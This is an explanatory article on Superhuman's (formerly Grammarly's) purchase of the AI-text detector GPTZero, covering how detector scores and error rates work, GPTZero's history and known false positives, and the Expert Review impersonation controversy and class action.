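# Superhuman's acquisition of the AI text detector GPTZero

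## The deal in brief and how to read a detector's score

On 23 June 2026 the software company Superhuman, called Grammarly until October 2025, announced that it had agreed to buy GPTZero. GPTZero is an online service that estimates whether a person or an AI program wrote a text, and its users include teachers, publishers and hiring managers. The purchase looked odd to observers such as Washenko (*Superhuman has acquired AI authenticity service GPTZero*, 2026) because Superhuman, whose most popular product is an AI writing assistant, would now also sell a tool for detecting AI writing.

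The buyer's name has misled some reporters. Until 2025, "Superhuman" meant an email app from a different firm. Grammarly announced in July of that year that it would buy the firm, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Grammarly acquires email client developer Superhuman* (2025). It took the app's name for the whole company on 29 October, according to the date on destinationCRM's *Grammarly Rebrands as Superhuman, Introduces Superhuman Suite and Superhuman Go* (2025). Grammarly (2025) listed four products under the new name: Grammarly, the writing assistant, which kept its old name; Coda, a workspace for shared documents; Superhuman Mail, the email app; and Superhuman Go, an AI assistant that works inside other apps and websites.

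Readers who remember Superhuman only as an email app are likely to misread the deal. Torres (2026), in *Superhuman Acquires AI Detector GPTZero in Odd Pairing*, mistakes the buyer for an email company and Grammarly for an outside partner that helped the buyer build a detector. The headline of a Chinese-language report by 楊 (2026), *AI寫作攻防戰升級！電郵服務Superhuman收購偵測工具GPTZero*, also calls Superhuman an "email service", but the article explains the renaming correctly.

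### What a detector has to go on

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each word that could follow, adds one of the likelier ones and repeats until the passage is complete. As a result, LLMs tend to pick probable words very consistently, which makes their next word easier to guess than a person's. Turnitin, whose software checks student work for copying and AI writing, bases its detector on this difference.

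An AI text detector estimates from the text alone whether an LLM wrote it. Developers commonly train a detector on large collections of human and AI writing until it can tell the two apart by their patterns. Because each company trains on different data, two detectors can disagree about the same sentence. Superhuman made this point when it explained why it wanted GPTZero in addition to Grammarly's existing detector.

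There is a limit to what any such program can do, and Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets it out with some simple mathematics. Suppose that every essay comes either from a human source or from an AI source, that the two are equally common, and that the detector has perfect knowledge of how likely each source is to produce each possible essay. The best it can do is name the likelier source. It will then be wrong whenever the less likely source happened to be the real one. Added up over all possible essays, the smallest average error comes to

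½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the "total variation", measures how far apart the two sources are. It is 0 if they produce exactly the same essays with the same probabilities, and 1 if they have no possible essay in common. With a TV of 0.9, for instance, a perfect detector would still get 5% of essays wrong. No cleverer program can improve on this figure using the same text, though a longer text may contain more evidence. Certainty about a single essay would require that no human could have written it, which is hard to maintain about ordinary prose.

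The formula doesn't give the size of the overlap in practice, which can only be determined by testing. The overlap may be small for long student essays and large for short, conventional emails. Either way, a detector can provide stronger or weaker evidence, but not proof.

Three other tools answer related questions, and people often confuse them with detectors.

A plagiarism checker compares a document with a large collection of existing sources and marks the passages that match, so a teacher can open the source and see what was copied. It may find nothing in text from an LLM, which mostly produces new wording. When an AI detector flags an essay, the teacher has no original to compare it with. Turnitin sells both kinds of check and scores them separately. Its similarity score is the share of the text that matches something in its collection, and it has no effect on the AI percentage.

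A watermark is a hidden signal that a text generator adds as it writes. For example, an LLM could pick words from a secret half of the vocabulary slightly more often. Readers wouldn't notice, but someone with the key could count the words from that half and find far more than expected by chance. In Schnell's terms, a watermark moves the AI source further from the human one, which reduces their overlap. It helps only with text from LLMs whose operators chose to add it.

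A writing record is a log of how someone typed, pasted and edited a document. Superhuman offers one in Grammarly under the name Authorship, and GPTZero has Replay, which captures the work keystroke by keystroke, according to The Next Web's *A Princeton grad’s $30M AI detector is selling to Superhuman* (2026). The log contains information that the finished prose lacks, but it has to be running while the person writes. It can also mislead, since a student could retype a chatbot's answer from another screen. Schnell has a similar reservation about signed provenance records, which attach a cryptographically signed history to a document, because a valid signature does not make that history true or complete.

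An instructor can also talk to the student. Schnell argues that asking why an example is there, or what would follow if an assumption changed, produces fresh evidence, whereas a detector can only analyze text that has already been written. But this evidence differs in kind from a detector's score, because a good answer shows that the student understands the argument. A nervous student may also do badly for reasons unrelated to AI.

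### What "50% AI" can mean

Detectors usually give their result as a percentage, which looks more exact than it is. In their technical report on GPTZero's detector, Adam, Cui and colleagues (*GPTZero*, 2026) point out that a score of "50% AI-generated" on a student's essay can mean either that AI certainly wrote half of the text or that there is a 50% chance AI wrote all of it. The first reading makes a strong case that the student used AI, while the second doesn't favor either conclusion.

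Companies define their scores differently. Turnitin's percentage is the share of examined sentences that it labels as AI. Its model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, and Turnitin labels every sentence above a threshold. It doesn't examine headings, lists, references or tables, so 50% of the examined prose may be much less than half of the document. Turnitin shows an asterisk for results below 20% because it considers the risk of a false alarm too high. Pangram, another detection company, also reports a share of the document, and includes text that a person wrote with AI assistance.

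GPTZero's percentage is a degree of confidence. GPTZero explains in its help pages that "100% AI" means high confidence that AI wrote the document as a whole, not that AI wrote every sentence. Similarly, a result of 93% human and 6% AI does not mean that AI wrote 6% of the words, a common misunderstanding that the company corrects in *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results*.

The difference matters when someone compares two services. Suppose a student wrote 20 sentences of a 40-sentence essay, an LLM wrote the other 20, and both programs analyse it correctly. Turnitin would show 50%, while GPTZero, which has a separate "Mixed" label for such cases, might show 95% for that label and very little for "AI". If every sentence in another essay looks mildly suspicious but falls just short of the threshold, a share-of-text score will be zero, while a confidence score could land somewhere in the middle.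 Neither program has made a mistake in either case, but a teacher who thinks both scores measure the same thing will conclude that the detectors contradict each other.

According to Schnell, a percentage can also be a raw model score that the developer has rescaled to run from 0 to 100, or a ranking against a reference collection. Readers can find out which it is only from the developer's documentation.

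### How often a flag is wrong

Judging a detector's verdicts requires three figures. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector labels as AI. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of AI-written texts that it labels as AI. Both describe how the detector performs on a given kind of writing. The third figure, the base rate, is the share of AI-written texts among all the texts checked, and it depends on who submits the texts.

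A developer can trade recall against false positives by moving the threshold at which the program flags text. With a stricter threshold, the program wrongly flags fewer writers but misses more AI text. Turnitin aims to keep its false-positive rate below 1% and accepts that it will miss some AI text as a result. It says that when it marks half of a document as AI, the true share could be as high as 65%. Adam and colleagues also compare GPTZero with freely available detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%, because they consider false positives seriously harmful to writers.

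All of these rates depend on what counts as AI-written, and there is no agreed definition. The awkward cases Schnell lists include a writer who drafts an essay alone and asks an AI program to correct the grammar, one who takes an outline from the program and writes every sentence, and one who gets a full draft from it and rebuilds each paragraph. Two detectors that flag exactly the same essays will have different false-positive rates if only one's developers counted corrected grammar as AI writing. The question is pressing for Superhuman because it owns Grammarly, whose purpose is to correct people's writing.

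Setting that problem aside, suppose a detector has a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and a university runs 1,000 essays through it. If 200 of the essays are AI-written, the detector flags 194 of them and misses 6. It also flags 8 of the 800 human essays, so about 4% of its 202 flags are wrong.

Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 essays are AI-written. The detector flags nearly all of them, but it also flags 1% of the 990 human essays, which is again about 10. About half of the flagged essays were therefore written by humans. The detector and its advertised error rates are the same in both cases, but the share of AI-written essays is different.

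A false-positive rate of 1% means that the detector flags 1% of human-written essays. It is often misread as a 1% chance that a flagged student is innocent. That chance is the share of flagged essays that are human-written, and it depends heavily on how many of the essays checked are AI-written. Schnell's example uses a weaker detector, with a recall of 95% (the share of AI-written essays it flags) and a false-positive rate of 5%. If 1% of the essays are AI-written, only about 16% of its flags are correct. If half of the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct.

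By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, a flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by the detector's recall divided by its false-positive rate. Here that is 97% divided by 1%, or 97. With 200 AI essays among 1,000, the odds start at 1 to 4, and a flag raises them to 97 to 4. With 10 among 1,000, they start at 1 to 99 and end at 97 to 99, roughly even. The flag is strong evidence in both cases, but the starting odds are much lower in the second.

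When few essays are AI-written, cutting false positives makes a detector's flags more reliable than raising recall does. In the class with 10 AI essays, raising recall from 97% to 100% would still leave about half of the flags wrong. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would leave about one false flag for every ten correct ones.

Teachers seldom know the base rate in their own classes, and the mix in a company's tests is a poor guide to it. Adam and colleagues, for instance, test GPTZero on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts for each kind of writing, which is a sensible way to measure recall and false positives. With that even mix, 99% of the flags from the detector in the example would be right, but that share would be lower in a class where few students use AI. A confidence score also depends on the mix. A developer who adjusts "98% AI" until it is correct 98% of the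 time on a half-and-half collection has built a 50% base rate into the score.

Teachers often have other evidence about the student, such as earlier drafts or supervised work, and this can greatly raise or lower the starting odds. Turnitin tells instructors not to act on its percentage alone. Schnell points out that even when a flag is correct, it takes further evidence to get from "an LLM produced this text" to "this student used one", and more still to get to "this student broke the rules". A student whose course allows grammar tools could have an LLM tidy every sentence of an essay and receive a flag that is accurate by the detector's own definition, despite having done nothing wrong.

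## 2023 and 2024: GPTZero's first method, early errors and growth

GPTZero began as a holiday project. In the autumn of 2022 Edward Tian, a 22-year-old in his final year at Princeton University, was studying how to detect text from GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, at the university's Natural Language Processing Lab. He was majoring in computer science with a minor in journalism, and his thesis was also about AI detection, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Edward Tian ’23 creates GPTZero, software to detect plagiarism*. So when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, he already had some of the code he needed for GPTZero on his laptop.

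Over the winter break, Tian turned it into a web app in a Toronto coffee shop. This took three days, with help from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on GPT-3, according to Michigan Public's *This 22-year-old is trying to save us from ChatGPT*. He released the app on 2 January 2023 and expected a few dozen people to try it. More than 30,000 tried it within a week, and it crashed, according to Michigan Public's *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote* (2023). Streamlit, the free platform that hosted the app, gave him more memory to keep it running. Tian's own article, *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, puts the first week's users at half a million, but press reports from that month and later give the lower figure.

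Venture capitalists soon contacted Tian. The *Daily Princetonian* reported that he had decided not to sell the software and would concentrate on improving it. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet*, he had been heading for a career in journalism and had just accepted a fellowship with an investigations team at the *New York Times*.

Alex Cui, a friend from high school in Toronto, joined him as co-founder and chief technology officer. As an undergraduate at Caltech, Cui had helped build a browser extension against "fake news". It drew national attention but then faded, which Cui thought was because the team took too long to follow it up. By January 2023 he was at the University of Toronto, finishing a master's degree that involved self-driving trucks, and he gave up a doctorate to work on GPTZero. *Finding ChatGPT*, the university's admiring profile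 of him, mentions that the university discourages its teachers from using any AI detector.

### Perplexity and burstiness

The first GPTZero took two measurements of a text. One was perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to a language model. To calculate it, a program runs the text through a model and notes, at each word, the probability that the model gave to that word on the basis of the words before it. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the standard definition, the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

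perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

Here n is the number of words scored, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but whole words make for a simpler example. Suppose a model has read "I'd" and gives these probabilities, all invented, to the rest of "I'd like a cup of coffee":

| Word | Probability | −ln(probability) |
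|---|---|---|
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| a | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| cup | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| coffee | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The last column adds up to about 6.2, or 1.24 per word, so the perplexity is exp(1.24), or about 3.5. The model has predicted these words about as well as if it had been picking each time from three or four equally likely candidates. The word "spiders" could replace "coffee", a contrast borrowed from Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023). If "spiders" has a probability of 0.00001, its entry in the last column is 11.5, and the perplexity rises to about 26, more than seven times the original score.

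Text from an LLM tends to have low perplexity. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers train LLMs by reducing the average negative log-probability used to calculate perplexity, so a model is likely to assign high probability to its own output. Tian's rule of thumb was that text with a perplexity above 85 was more likely than not written by a human, though he added that there is no absolute scale.

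A perplexity threshold is meaningful only for a particular model and a particular way of measuring. In Hugging Face's guide, an older model, GPT-2 Large, gets a perplexity of 19.4 on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles when the text is cut into separate blocks, and 16.4 when the blocks overlap, which gives the model more preceding text to go on. Both results are far below 85, even though people wrote the articles.

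The second measurement, burstiness, is the variation between sentences. Press accounts often explained it as a mixture of long and short sentences, but Tian's definition also covers how much perplexity varies over the document. Suppose the four sentences of one text have perplexities of 20, 22, 21 and 21, and those of another have 8, 45, 12 and 19. Both average 21, but the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is about 0.7 for the first text and 14 for the second, so the first would look more like AI. Tian reasoned that anyone can write one AI-like sentence by accident, but people tend to vary their phrasing over a whole document, whereas a model keeps applying the same rule to choose the next word.

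GPTZero's first method took little computing power and was easy to explain. GPTZero replaced it in autumn 2023 with a model that learns from examples, though in 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization, still described the detector as relying on perplexity.

### The Constitution and other false alarms

Low perplexity shows only that a language model could easily have produced a text. People also write a lot of predictable prose. Legal documents and some academic writing follow set forms, and much everyday writing consists of stock phrases.

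In the best-known false positive, a screenshot that spread in April 2023 showed that GPTZero had labeled part of the US Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". Ars Technica found that ZeroGPT, a competitor with a similar name, also labeled it as AI-written, while OpenAI's detector rated it unclear. Detectors also flagged passages from the Bible.

This had more to do with repetition than style. The Constitution appears so often in LLMs' training data that a model can more or less recite it, so the model assigns a high probability to each successive word. Tian told Ars Technica that GPTZero predicts which text LLMs are likely to generate, and that they are likely to generate text like the Constitution. The explanation is sound, but it implies that the program was measuring predictability rather than authorship.

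A more careful calculation reduces the problem without removing it. Hans and colleagues built a detector called Binoculars, which divides a text's log-perplexity (the average before the final exponential) by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to a closely related model. This second figure is a baseline for how surprising an LLM's own writing would be in that context. Human text averages about 1, and Binoculars flags anything below about 0.9 as AI-written. Three of 11 famous texts scored below that threshold, including the Constitution, which had the lowest score at 0.76.

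The baseline also deals with the opposite error, classifying AI text as human. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. "Capybara" and "astrophysicist" seldom occur together, so the answer has a high perplexity for any program that hasn't seen the request. A detector using perplexity alone would classify it as human writing, but Binoculars correctly flagged it as AI-generated.

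### Essays by non-native English writers

In April 2023, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) presented evidence that was more worrying for students. The Stanford University group collected 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders for comparison. The TOEFL essays dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

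They ran both sets through seven detectors in March 2023: GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Originality.AI, Sapling, Crossplag, the checker from the education group Quill.org, and an older OpenAI detector built for GPT-2. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, which had markedly lower perplexity than the rest. Only two TOEFL essays were not flagged by any detector.

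The study's main figures are averages. *The Algorithm Grading Your Words*, a student project that reanalyzed the data, gives individual false-positive rates on the TOEFL essays of 51.6% for GPTZero, 75.8% for Originality.AI and 48.4% for ZeroGPT. The project isn't a strong source, but its figures fit the range of 48% to 76% that Hans and colleagues give for the detectors in the study.

This comparison alone can't establish that language background caused the difference, because the two groups also differed in age, country and assignment. Liang and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average rate of flags fell from 61% to 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. The rise is hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had rewritten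 the essays and a flag was no longer plainly wrong. The fall is more informative, because it shows that detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after an LLM had edited them, the opposite of what a teacher would want.

The researchers also looked at 1,574 papers accepted by a 2023 machine-learning conference that had a submission deadline before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had somewhat lower perplexity, even after adjusting for review ratings. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the statistical evidence was modest (a p-value of about 0.03).

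People who did use ChatGPT could easily avoid detection. The group had ChatGPT write 31 college application essays, then told it to elevate them with "literary language". The highest detection rate among the seven programs dropped from 100% to 13%.

Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, already an old model. The problem also seems avoidable for a statistical detector. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website for learners of English, and did equally well on grammar-corrected versions of the same essays. However, the test included no native writers, so it doesn't show whether Binoculars is equally accurate for native and non-native writers.

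The results also show that an accuracy claim means little without a description of the writing tested. In January, Tian tested GPTZero on BBC news articles and AI-written articles with the same headlines and reported a false-positive rate below 2%, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In May, the company claimed 99% accuracy on human text and about 85% on AI text, according to ETCentric's *GPTZero Fights Online AI Disinformation, School Plagiarism*. Both claims could be true for professional journalism but badly misleading for the writing of a class of language learners.

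### OpenAI gives up on its own detector

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its own detector on 31 January 2023. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the program labeled 26% of AI-written texts as "likely AI-written" and wrongly gave 9% of human-written texts the same label. At those rates, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by only about three. If one essay in ten came from an LLM, roughly three-quarters of the flags would be wrong.

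OpenAI took the rates from a "challenge set" of English texts. It warned that the classifier was very unreliable below 1,000 characters and much worse in languages other than English, and that it could assign extremely high confidence to a wrong answer. It also said that nobody can tell whether a person or an AI wrote a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, since the correct list is always the same. On 20 July 2023, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI withdrew the classifier because of its "low rate of accuracy".

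OpenAI had trained its classifier on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topics, while the first GPTZero relied on perplexity. Replacing perplexity with a trained model did not guarantee success. The review article *AI for scientific integrity* describes a 2023 test based on questions from 32 university courses, in which GPTZero missed 32% of the AI-written answers and OpenAI's classifier missed 49%. After an automatic paraphrasing tool reworded the answers, the two programs missed 95% and 98%, respectively.

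### What GPTZero changed

Tian never claimed that the app was foolproof, and he began to describe its purpose differently under criticism. In the summer of 2023 he told Ars Technica that he didn't want anyone to use GPTZero to punish students. He would rather have schools and school boards use it to find out how much their students used AI overall. He said the next version would highlight "what's most human" in a text instead of detecting AI. Ars Technica noted, however, that the company's website still advertised a product "built for educators" and listed universities that supposedly used it.

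GPTZero kept detecting AI text but added other kinds of evidence. On 15 January 2023, an updated version began highlighting the sentences it rated as likely AI-written, which gave teachers more to examine than a single verdict. GPTZero later offered writing records as well. It made a more basic change in autumn 2023, when it introduced a new model. The company now answers the Stanford study with results from that model's successors. In November 2026 it reported that its latest version flagged none of the study's 91 TOEFL essays, which have been public since 2023.

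### Investors and the teachers' union

GPTZero kept growing despite the errors. On 10 May 2023 GPTZero (2023) announced that it had 1.2 million users and had raised $3.5 million in a seed round, a startup's first substantial investment. The investors included the venture firms Uncork Capital and Neo, and Mark Thompson, a former chief executive of the *New York Times*. Jack Altman, whose brother Sam runs OpenAI, and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI developer Stability AI, also invested, even though GPTZero was meant to detect those companies' output. Tian told Fast Company Middle East that the backers wanted a tool for journalism that could help combat disinformation.

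Schools remained GPTZero's core market. In October 2023 the company, which then had 15 people, partnered with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest teachers' union in the United States. CBS News reported in *American Federation of Teachers partners with AI identification platform, GPTZero* that the union was paying for detection and certification tools more tailored than GPTZero's free ones. Under the terms the AFT published, the first 15,000 teachers to register would get unlimited use of the detector for a school year, and the rest of the union's 1.8 million members would get priority access to new teaching tools and workshops. Tian used the announcement to argue that schools should stop treating AI use as a form of plagiarism.

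In June 2024 GPTZero (2024) announced a further $10 million from a Series A round led by the venture firm Footwork. Its founders said in TechCrunch's *GPTZero’s founders, still in their 20s, have a profitable AI detection startup* (2024) that the company hadn't been looking for money and had been profitable for several months. It had more in the bank than the $13.5 million it had raised in total. Users had grown from 1 million to 4 million in a year. TechCrunch guessed that the company was worth about $50 million before the new investment, assuming the investors took a typical 20% stake, but $10 million for 20% would imply a value of $50 million afterwards.

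The growth figures in the same article are hard to reconcile. The founders said that annual recurring revenue (current subscription income, expressed as a yearly rate) had grown 500%, or sixfold, in six months. Footwork's co-founder Nikhil Basu Trivedi said that users and revenue had "more than doubled, maybe even tripled" since January. Neither gave a dollar amount. Sacra, which researches private companies, later estimated that annual recurring revenue was $6.8 million at the end of 2024.

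Cui told TechCrunch that GPTZero's advantage over other detectors was its data, which by then included millions of examples of human and AI text. The company had also gained customers outside schools, including hiring managers, grant-writing organizations, government procurement agencies and people who label training data for AI developers. The labelers needed to keep AI-written text out of the data because, Tian said, models get worse when they learn from other models' output.

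## 2009 to spring 2026: how Grammarly became Superhuman

Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, is a much older and larger company than GPTZero. Max Lytvyn, Dmytro Lider and Alex Shevchenko founded Grammarly to help people correct their writing. The company gives 2009 as its founding year, though a Reuters story on the news site TechCentral gives 2005. All three founders live in Canada or have ties to it, according to BetaKit's *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero* (2026).

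By mid-2025 Grammarly could write new text from scratch as well as check existing drafts, SiliconANGLE reported. Barker (2025), in *Grammarly Revisited*, a post for Carleton College in Minnesota, counted it among the most-used generative AI tools, with more web traffic than Microsoft's Copilot or Anthropic's Claude but less than ChatGPT. Traffic is only a rough measure of how much people used Grammarly to generate text, since many visitors probably still came to check their grammar.

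Grammarly's AI features rely on other companies' models. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* names OpenAI's GPT, and the technology journalist Casey Newton describes the business as reselling the output of OpenAI and other suppliers at a markup. Those suppliers also sell chatbots that can edit a draft. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* (2026), Newton argues that they have made Grammarly's main product look like a relic. (He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which makes one of those chatbots.)

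Sacra's *Grammarly* estimates that revenue still grew, from $350 million in 2021 to $500 million in 2022 and $650 million at the end of 2024. Annual growth fell from about 43% to 12% over that period, then recovered to 19% in 2025. Sacra describes Grammarly as profitable, but the company had good reason to look for something else to sell.

### Coda, General Catalyst and the email app

Grammarly bought Coda, which makes a document workspace, in December 2024, according to Sacra's *Why Grammarly bought Superhuman*. Shishir Mehrotra, Coda's co-founder and chief executive, became head of the combined company. He had previously been chief product officer at YouTube. The purchase gave Grammarly a base for AI agents, which are programs that use an LLM to carry out tasks such as looking up information or filing a report.

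In May 2025 the investment firm General Catalyst provided Grammarly with $1 billion. Grammarly promised to repay the money, plus a percentage of the sales it generates by using it, as SiliconANGLE explained. It sold no new shares, which is how a startup usually raises this kind of money, so the existing owners kept their percentage of the company.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Grammarly spends $100 million of the money on advertising, the advertisements bring in $150 million of subscriptions, and General Catalyst's agreed share of that revenue is 10%. Grammarly then owes General Catalyst $115 million, which is the original $100 million plus $15 million. General Catalyst's profit depends on the sales its money produces, whereas a bank would charge interest whether or not the advertisements worked, and a shareholder would profit from any rise in the value of the whole company.

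The arrangement may also have suited Grammarly because selling shares in 2025 would have meant agreeing on a new price, quite possibly a lower one. Investors had valued the company at $13 billion in 2021, about 37 times Sacra's estimate of that year's revenue. Newton doubts that it is still worth $13 billion.

On 1 July 2025 Grammarly announced that it was buying the email app now called Superhuman Mail. It did not disclose the price. Investors had valued the app's maker at $825 million in 2021, according to Reuters, or $850 million, according to SiliconANGLE. The app brought in about $35 million a year, a twentieth of Grammarly's revenue. Mehrotra said it had tens of thousands of users.

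He wanted the app because people spend so much time on email, about three hours a day for professionals by his estimate. Grammarly planned for its agents to work inside the inbox and draw on a user's documents and other data when drafting a reply. TechCentral reported that more than 100 employees moved to Grammarly with the app, including the app's chief executive, Rahul Vohra.

Sacra expected Grammarly to keep adding products, including spreadsheets, slides and team chat, until it had a full office suite. The company later bought Rows, an AI spreadsheet. The Next Web counts GPTZero as Mehrotra's fourth deal, after Coda, Superhuman Mail and Rows, although he was running Coda when Grammarly bought it.

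### Superhuman Go

The company took its new name on 29 October 2025 and launched Superhuman Go the same day. Grammarly works on the text a user is writing, while Go is meant to bring in information from elsewhere. In one of the company's examples, when a user is answering an important customer's email, Go retrieves the customer's account details from the sales database, reminds the user of recent support requests and helps word the reply. In another, it summarizes a customer's problem and files a bug report for the engineers.

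Some of Go's agents connect it to services such as Gmail and Microsoft Outlook. Others come from partner companies, including the study app Quizlet, and others are Grammarly's own writing agents. At launch Go ran in Grammarly's existing extension for the Chrome and Edge browsers, so the company could offer it to people who had already installed the grammar checker. Grammarly said its software already worked in more than a million apps and websites. It made all of Go's features free until 1 February 2026. Arizona State University signed up to be the first university to use the assistant.

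### How the company earns money

Most of the company's income comes from subscriptions. Basic corrections are free. For $12 a month, individuals can also have Grammarly rewrite sentences, adjust their tone and generate text from a prompt, according to Romer-Friedman and Berman's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against the company. Businesses and universities buy their own plans. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026), many British and American universities subscribe and direct students to the software. Grammarly lists Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania among its clients.

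Reuters reported in July 2025 that Grammarly's annual revenue exceeded $700 million. Romer-Friedman and Berman attribute the figure to the company, and Sacra estimates $700 million of annual recurring revenue for May 2025. The three figures are probably not independent. In June 2026 The Next Web still gave revenue as "$700m-plus" and put education's share at about a third, which would be more than $230 million a year.

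The figure of 40 million daily users also comes from the company. It gave essentially the same number in July 2025, October 2025 and June 2026, so either the total has barely changed or the company hasn't updated the figure. Most of these users probably don't pay for the software themselves. At $144 a year, fewer than five million individual subscriptions would bring in the whole $700 million, and some of that money comes from institutions.

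Counts of institutional customers vary more, and Grammarly's own figure is the safer one to use. The company claimed 50,000 organizations and 3,000 educational institutions as customers when it changed its name, whereas SiliconANGLE had reported more than 500,000 organizations a few months earlier.

### A detector for people who write

The writing agents Grammarly released in August 2025 included an originality check, and by March 2026 the $12 plan included plagiarism and AI-text detection.

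Grammarly sold this plan to individual writers, so a student could check an essay before handing it in. The same plan could also generate an essay from a prompt, so it already included the combination that critics objected to in June 2026.

Superhuman has since presented detection as a starting point, saying that readers may also need to know how someone produced a text, which its Authorship feature records. But the company gave this explanation when announcing the GPTZero deal, so it is weak evidence of why Grammarly built a detector. A simpler explanation is that a third of Grammarly's revenue came from education, where teachers wanted to identify AI writing and students feared false accusations. Using Grammarly could itself cause a student trouble with a detector, which gave the company an obvious reason to include one.

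### Expert Review

Grammarly released eight specialized AI agents in the summer of 2025, according to The A.V. Club's *Grammarly's AI is recruiting writers, alive and dead*. One of them, Expert Review, gave paying users feedback on their writing under the names of real authors, scholars and journalists. They included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the former US Federal Trade Commissioner Julie Brill. Some, such as the astronomer Carl Sagan, were dead. Grammarly does not appear to have sought permission to use any of their names.

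A user pasted in a draft and clicked a button. The program displayed messages that it was reading the text and finding experts to review it, then that it was applying ideas from a particular person, with a short biography. Comments appeared beside individual passages, each with an expert's name and a brief instruction such as "Sharpen the opening". Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, with a note that the expert had "inspired" it and a button for inserting sample text. Users could not pick a reviewer, but they could influence the selection by clicking on topics.

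LLMs from other companies generated all of this. Mehrotra later said that the agent used publicly available information to produce suggestions inspired by influential people's published work. Grammarly's support page carried a disclaimer that the names implied no affiliation or endorsement. Newton pointed out that it came a few hundred words below a promise of "insights from leading professionals".

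Grammarly had also advertised "expert feedback" and "subject matter expertise" in its October 2025 press release about the new name. The version on Grammarly's blog is nearly identical but lacks both phrases. It isn't clear whether the company removed them after the criticism or never included them there.

Newton tried the tool on a colleague's report about a protest at OpenAI. Under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, it recommended opening with sensory details, such as a chant echoing off glass towers. This is ordinary writing advice, but a reporter could include such details only if they were true. The investigative journalist Julia Angwin found that the tool gave worse advice under her name, suggesting that a writer add an anecdote about a fictional person. The Authors Guild quoted her as saying that doing so could end a journalist's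 career.

The poor quality described in PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* has a good explanation. An LLM can learn an author's style from published books and articles, but these contain almost nothing about what the author tells other writers to change, so a model trained on everything an editor has published could still fail to learn how that person edits.

### The criticism of March 2026

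The feature had been available for about seven months when Wired and then The Verge reported on it in early March 2026. The Verge found many technology journalists among the experts, including several of its own current and former staff. Some biographies gave outdated job titles, which Grammarly could have corrected by contacting the experts.

John Kaag, a philosophy professor at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that using scholars' names implied an endorsement they had never given. The company said the experts had inspired the suggestions but had not taken part. Kaag rejected this, arguing that Grammarly used the names to make its AI feedback seem more credible. He has a stake in a different approach because he recorded 30 hours of commentary for a chatbot about Thoreau's *Walden* whose maker contracts with its experts.

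Newton asked how much worse Expert Review was than an ordinary chatbot. Anyone can ask ChatGPT to edit a draft the way Casey Newton would, and it will do so without his permission, payment to him or a disclaimer. He still thought Grammarly had behaved worse, though by less than he would have liked. A chatbot imitates a named person when a user asks it to, whereas Grammarly compiled a list of real people, presented them to users who hadn't asked for them and charged for the result.

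The company kept the feature at first. On 9 March it told Newton that it wanted to give experts more control over the use of their names, and that they could opt out by email. This option didn't help experts who had died or who didn't know that Grammarly was using their names.

Two days later Superhuman disabled Expert Review. The company apologized and said it had "clearly missed the mark", according to beSpacific's *Grammarly says it will stop using AI to clone experts without permission*. Mehrotra wrote on LinkedIn that he wanted a future version in which experts choose to take part, decide how the tool represents their knowledge and control the business terms. Later that month he discussed the controversy on The Verge's podcast, in an interview published as *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*. The two sides had arranged the interview before the story broke, as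 a general conversation about AI and software.

### The class action

Angwin sued on 11 March, a few hours after Superhuman announced it was withdrawing the feature. She has reported on technology and privacy for 25 years and founded The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology companies. The case, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc.*, is in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name appeared in Expert Review without their consent, which her lawyers estimate is hundreds of people or more. The court would first have to certify the group as a class.

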